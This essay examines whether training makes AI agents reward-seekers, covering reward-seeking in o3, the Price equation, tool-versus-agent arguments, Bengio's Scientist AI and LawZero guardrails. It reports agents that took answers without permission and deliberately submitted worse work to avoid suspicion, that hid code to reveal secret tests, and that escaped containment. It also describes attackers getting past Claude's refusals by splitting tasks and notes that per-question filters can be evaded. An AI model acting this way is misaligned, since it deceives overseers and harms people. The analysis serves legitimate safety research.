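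It isn't clear how general this is. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others, and all the versions came from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. A single course project with a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

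The kind of training probably matters. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### How a habit spreads when nobody rewards it

OpenAI did not set out to reward o3 for thinking about its grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such a trait can spread anyway, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection:

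$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, $\omega$ is the factor by which a training update multiplies that answer's probability, and $\Delta T$ is the change in the trait's average level. The trait spreads if the answers that show it gain more probability than the others, whatever the reward was meant to encourage.

Suppose that in 20% of its attempts, a model considers what the grader will check, and these attempts do slightly better than the others. An update multiplies their probability by 1.1, which raises their share to 22%. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the update also multiplies the probability of the other attempts by 0.975. If the habit of considering the grader keeps the same relative advantage, its share reaches about 46% after ten updates.

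Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from "another person". They rewarded only correct answers, but measured how much wrong hints influenced the model. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. The equation is useful for tracking a trait during training, but it is true by definition and can't predict which traits will correlate with high rewards.

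Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a similar framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reward-seeking in particular should spread. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

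Suppose a company has 100,000 training attempts. If it divides them evenly among ten environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced in 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that falls to 100. Working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100,000 either way. In the post's model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out very rare. This is a bit worrying because developers have been adding as many kinds of environment as they can, partly to make their agents more general.

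### Subgoals that nobody wrote down

Bengio's 2023 reply that subgoals can emerge without anyone programming them has held up well for ordinary, useful subgoals. Voyager was already choosing its own Minecraft tasks that year, and an agent that does a week's worth of programming has to choose many intermediate steps that no user listed.

There is also good evidence that agents form subgoals nobody wanted. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a task's secret tests. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an agent that, while working on a task, took harmful steps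 nobody had asked for.

Bengio also made a stronger claim in the FAQ, that self-preservation and the pursuit of power could emerge as subgoals because they help with almost any other goal. The examples above are weaker evidence for this claim. A model can hide a stolen answer to protect its score on one task without any concern for its own future. Højmark and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it would give the same result whether a model wanted the grader's approval as an end in itself or sought it so that developers wouldn't modify the model.

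### Is it only imitation?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still deny that the agents have goals of their own. Language models learn from text that is full of people pursuing goals. When a story's hero is determined to open a door and the key doesn't fit, the hero usually tries something else, so a model that is good at continuing stories will do the same. On this view, the scaffold provides the beginning of a story about an agent with a goal, and the model continues it. The scheming in some transcripts also follows a plot that is familiar from the training text. The sceptic would therefore expect the model not to keep the goal if someone deleted it from the prompt.

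Everitt and colleagues suggest that language models may not be best understood as agents, citing an article by Farrell, Gopnik and others that describes large AI models as cultural and social technologies.

An agent that only imitates a thief can still empty a bank account, so the sceptic's view isn't reassuring in itself. But it leads to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

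| Change | If the model is imitating goal pursuit | If the model has a lasting aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the history with actions that serve another goal | It continues the new pattern | It returns to its original goal |
| Disguise the task without making it harder | It does worse, because the text is less familiar | It does about as well |
| Change what it believes will achieve the aim, without showing anyone acting on that belief | It carries on much as before | It changes its actions to suit |
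| Give it unrelated tasks with different instructions | Its aims change with the instructions | The same aim keeps showing up |

Goal drift supports the sceptic, since the 2025 agents tended to continue the pattern in their history. The evidence on disguised tasks is more mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that changing the environment without changing its difficulty did not disrupt the agent's behaviour, nor did having to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant features that looked like goals did affect its behaviour, as we would expect from a system that responds to familiar cues.

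The o3 experiments are the hardest for the sceptic to explain. Højmark and colleagues' documents described what graders reward but never how AI models behave, so that the model would have no behaviour to copy. The late version still changed its actions to fit the rewards described, and it did so much more than the early version, although both had learned from the same original text. Reinforcement learning seems to have added something that imitation of that text doesn't explain.

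The sceptic could reply that training taught the model to play a new character who likes to please graders. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* takes roughly this view. It treats a model's motivations as internal features that the model uses to simulate personas, without assuming that it feels desires. But if training makes the model play this character in almost every task, the disagreement has little practical importance, because the model will act much like one that wants high scores.

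It is less clear that any model plays one character that consistently. Reward-seeking showed up in many of the coding tests but varied in strength, and Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in ordinary conversation. A reward-seeker's record under supervision would also be a poor guide to what it would do on a long job that nobody was grading, because its good behaviour would have depended on expecting a grader to reward it.

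## Can a model be kept safe by leaving its goals out?

If training can give a model aims that nobody chose, one response is to build a model that has no aims and only answers questions. But if Bengio was right that a wrapper can turn such a model into an agent, this doesn't protect people from what others build with it, even if the model itself is safe.

A wrapper brings the danger back only if three things are true. Someone must be able to ask the oracle a long series of questions without its owner stopping them. Someone with that access must be willing to build an agent, whether out of malice or because agents are useful. And the oracle's answers must be good enough to produce dangerous action when run through a loop.

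Willingness is the hardest of these to rule out. ChaosGPT appeared within weeks of AutoGPT, although its creator had little to gain from it. Ability was the premise that failed in 2023, because GPT-4 was much better at answering than at acting. But it is less likely to fail for an oracle that is accurate about the consequences of actions. The wrapper can then list some possible actions, ask how likely each one is to lead to the goal, and take the best:

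$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; P(\text{goal reached} \mid h_t, \text{take action } a).$$

Asking about 20 candidate actions on each of 50 turns takes 1,000 questions. Something still has to suggest good candidates, and a real oracle could be wrong about unusual situations. But the closer an oracle comes to its specification, the better the agent built from it. So access is the premise people can most directly control.

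### Tools and agents before ChatGPT

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about superintelligent AI, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve, and the driver can always ignore the route.

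Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. As long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can build the tool version. Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence.

But if the second step is separate software, anyone who has the first can execute its output instead of summarizing it, which is roughly what AutoGPT did with GPT-4. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, argued instead that a tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously how AI would or should develop.

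The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would turn tools into agents because agents perform better. Part of the argument is economic, since people who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and having a person approve every step slows the work. Suppose a job takes an hour, including six minutes of human approvals. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about six and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the person. Removing the person would make it about 12 times faster again. Gwern's chess example concerns quality as well as speed. In contests where people played with computer help, they at first improved the computer's moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

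Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can answer questions better by choosing which data to examine, how long to think and when to look something up. It can also just answer, as a tool does, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. This is true given enough training data, but it doesn't show that training a real model to act makes its answers more trustworthy, and o3's growing tendency to side with its grader is a reason to doubt that it does.

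*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) addresses a different problem, that an oracle might manipulate the people who read its answers. One design occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it and rewards the oracle for accuracy only in those cases, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Another limits the oracle to choosing from a short list of answers. Both designs deal with the oracle's own motives, but neither stops a reader from putting its answers into a loop.

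Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed something less passive than an oracle. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design, while people would decide whether to build it. Together, the services could be superintelligent without any single agent pursuing a long-term goal. Drexler did not deny that people could also build such agents. A later forum comment, *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

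Events since 2023 favour Gwern on what companies would build. OpenAI's Deep Research also supports his argument about intelligence, since it answers hard questions better by choosing what to search for and read. Karnofsky was right about the early years, when GPT-3 and ChatGPT had broad abilities and very little agency. The evidence for Drexler's view is mixed. Most agents in 2026 do a bounded job for a user and then stop, much like a service. But one general model often does the coding, research and bookings, and the jobs keep getting longer.

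### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Bengio's own proposal for a safe oracle is the Scientist AI. In the 2025 paper that introduced it, Bengio and colleagues describe a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. In symbols, with $D$ for the data, $T$ for a theory, $X$ for the question and $Y$ for a possible answer,

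$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T).$$

Suppose two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well. One implies a 20% chance of serious harm and the other implies none. The Scientist AI should answer 10%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the harmless theory and answer close to zero, because nothing in its training pushes it to keep both.

The system also has to avoid picking up goals from human text, so it would treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it and estimate separately whether it is true. It would keep no memory between questions, and its training would never depend on how its answers affect the world. Of the paper's three parts of agency, the design aims to keep intelligence, remove goal-directedness, and limit affordances to giving probabilities.

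Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could still turn a model built without goals into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently". The user would repeatedly ask the model what an agent would do to achieve a goal, which is the loop AutoGPT runs, but with a better oracle. Their remedy combines technical filters, security around the system, and law.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero researchers Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) maintained that scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can "easily" make a language model goal-directed. They concluded that LawZero would have to restrict access to the system, but were optimistic that a public version could be safe with two limits. Users could ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave, so they could not ask what an expert chemist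 would do to make LSD. A second copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

The ban on questions about agents would stop the loop that Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. It might not stop a wrapper that asks about the consequences of possible actions, since asking what happens when someone heats two chemicals together is a question about chemistry. The filter would have to catch that wrapper, but if it judges each question separately, it could approve fifty harmless-looking steps of a harmful plan.

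### What LawZero's safety case covers

In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through its own dishonesty. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most that training can multiply this share. Then

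$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. (These numbers are invented.)

The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the system checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. But errors in a neural network are often not independent, and a single blind spot about some kind of manipulation could cause thousands. Bengio and colleagues do not assume independence in the theorem, but they say that nobody can directly compute $R$ or $C$, so the theorem mostly shows what researchers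 would need to establish. The case for a small $C$ is that training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes, which is plausible but unproved.

Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem covers only danger that arises inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse or agents that someone builds on top of it. Bengio and colleagues write in the abstract that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They also note that individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful, and they leave methods for limiting the total risk to future work.

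LawZero itself intends to build such agents. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as "precisely the directions of current research". Unlike in an ordinary agent, the goals and actions would come from separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor would check each action. This is an advantage for someone who wants a safe agent, but other people could use the same predictor with their own code.

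### A guardrail on other agents

The first planned use of the Scientist AI is to check what other companies' agents do. The agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and the software blocks the action if the risk is too high. In the 2025 version, the Scientist AI considers several interpretations of a safety rule and can reject an action that breaks the rule under any plausible interpretation.

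The 2026 paper applies a similar test to the system's own answers by comparing the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If the probability of harm is $p_1$ with the answer and $p_0$ without it, the system withholds the answer when

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a limit that the designers choose. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3. With a limit of 1, the system would withhold it.

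A guardrail could help a lot when a company wants its agent to behave but can't be sure it will. It does much less about the wrapper problem, because someone who wants a dangerous agent won't install one. A guardrail also has to keep up with the agents it checks. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues said a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which is a demanding standard for a nonprofit to meet. If Gwern is right that agents become more intelligent by acting, a predictor that never acts could fall behind.

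Checking may be easier than acting. Fornasiere and colleagues point to mathematical proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. But they apply this comparison to the part of the Scientist AI that generates ideas, and an outside agent may not have to explain itself in a form that is easy to check.

LawZero has not yet shown that any of this works at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports CAN$300 million in later support from the governments of Canada and Germany.

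### Is there a real line between an oracle and an agent?

In a forum discussion of Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, one commenter objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest, although the program itself hasn't changed. The commenter also thought people could easily create an agent by accident, for example by asking an oracle what code to put in a robot and then using whatever it wrote.

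A defender of the approach replied that training matters a great deal, even if agency is a matter of degree. A system trained to raise a company's share price through years of rapid decisions would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it worked at all. A system trained only on whether its outputs are correct is at the other extreme. Someone might be able to turn it into an agent with a little scaffolding, but the defender argued that the situation is importantly different "if you have the choice not to".

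The defender also explained why following an oracle's advice doesn't automatically make the oracle an agent. An agent selects its outputs to bring about an outcome, so it chooses different ones if it expects people to resist, whereas an oracle should give the same answer whatever people plan to do with it. This is a good reason for someone who controls how people use the system to prefer an oracle. It offers little reassurance about an oracle in a feedback loop, and the defender agreed that scaffolding could in principle produce dangerous agency, just as long-horizon reinforcement learning can.

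Another commenter suggested that if agency helps a system solve problems, a less agentic system may need more computing power to cure the same disease. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer: learning how the world works may take less data than learning to answer every question about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on about a page, and a program can use them to generate unlimited practice games. But they acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods they propose only on small, specialised theories.

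The most general reply to the wrapper objection is that the objection applies to nearly every kind of safety research. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* points out that someone who knows how to build an agent with good goals could probably use the same methods to build one with bad goals. So the ease of adding goals doesn't make oracles worse than other approaches to safety, but it does mean that no design removes the need to control who uses the system and how.

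### Who can add autonomy to what

Someone who uses a model on a company's servers can build an agent around it, but the company can see the prompts, refuse them, and close the account. These controls can stop a dangerous agent, but may not do so in time. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had built software around Claude Code and used it against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by dividing the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

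People who have downloaded a model's weights face no such control. They can wrap the model, remove its refusals, or train it to act, which costs very little compared with building it. The developer cannot take the weights back. The main protection is that these models may be less capable than the best closed ones, but Dan and colleagues' tests showed that some are already good enough to serve as useful programming agents.

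If LawZero published the weights of a very capable Scientist AI, anyone could remove the limits on questions and add a loop. A safe oracle would therefore need much the same protection against theft as a dangerous agent.

The developers can add autonomy more thoroughly than anyone else, and they now do so routinely. They have the best models, the computing power and the training environments, and customers pay for agents that complete tasks. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed the pressures behind this work, including competition between companies and between armies. They cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, so even a small chance of building it first could justify an enormous investment. A company that sells agents also has less reason to refuse people who want to run them.

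The wrapper scenario is less central than it seemed in 2023, because the leading developers trained their models to be agents before anyone had built a superhuman oracle. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed agents that had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. At least one of these incidents, a breach at the AI company Hugging Face, involved OpenAI's own models and did not require a hobbyist to add a wrapper.

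The scenario would become important again if developers stopped building agents, for example because governments required the most capable models to be oracles that only answer questions. People who still wanted agents would then turn to anyone who could get a model and write a loop to run it as an agent, so the strength of the rule would depend on how well companies guarded access to their models.

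### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

A more modest proposal is to allow agents but limit their autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. They rank systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the software just prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of a program to run, which tool to use, and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

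They would not build systems at the top level, which they define as those that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Such a system might override human control. It could also spread the effects of an ordinary failure, such as an outsider hijacking an agent and telling it to leak private information. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

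The line is hard to apply to the agents people use. AutoGPT and mini-SWE-agent both write and run code, so they would reach the top of the scale unless a locked-down machine counts as a predefined constraint. If it does, safety depends largely on how securely the machine is locked down. Otherwise, the proposal rules out most coding agents, which are among the most useful agents.

Whether an agent writes code is also an imperfect measure of its danger. An agent with a fixed tool for making bank transfers could do more damage than one that writes programs on an isolated computer. Keeping a person nominally in charge may achieve little. Gwern compares human overseers to drivers who follow their GPS without thinking, and AutoGPT already let users approve a whole batch of commands in advance.

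These objections are stronger against the exact line than against limiting autonomy. A company can require approval for payments or for messages to strangers while letting an agent edit code freely. Google DeepMind already gets a lot of use from agents while people stay involved in most code changes. But as agents get faster and more reliable, human review will take up a growing share of the time, and a company that drops it will have an advantage. A rule that binds all the large companies would remove much of that advantage, but it would not bind someone running a downloaded model at home, who can connect it to a command line with a few lines of code.
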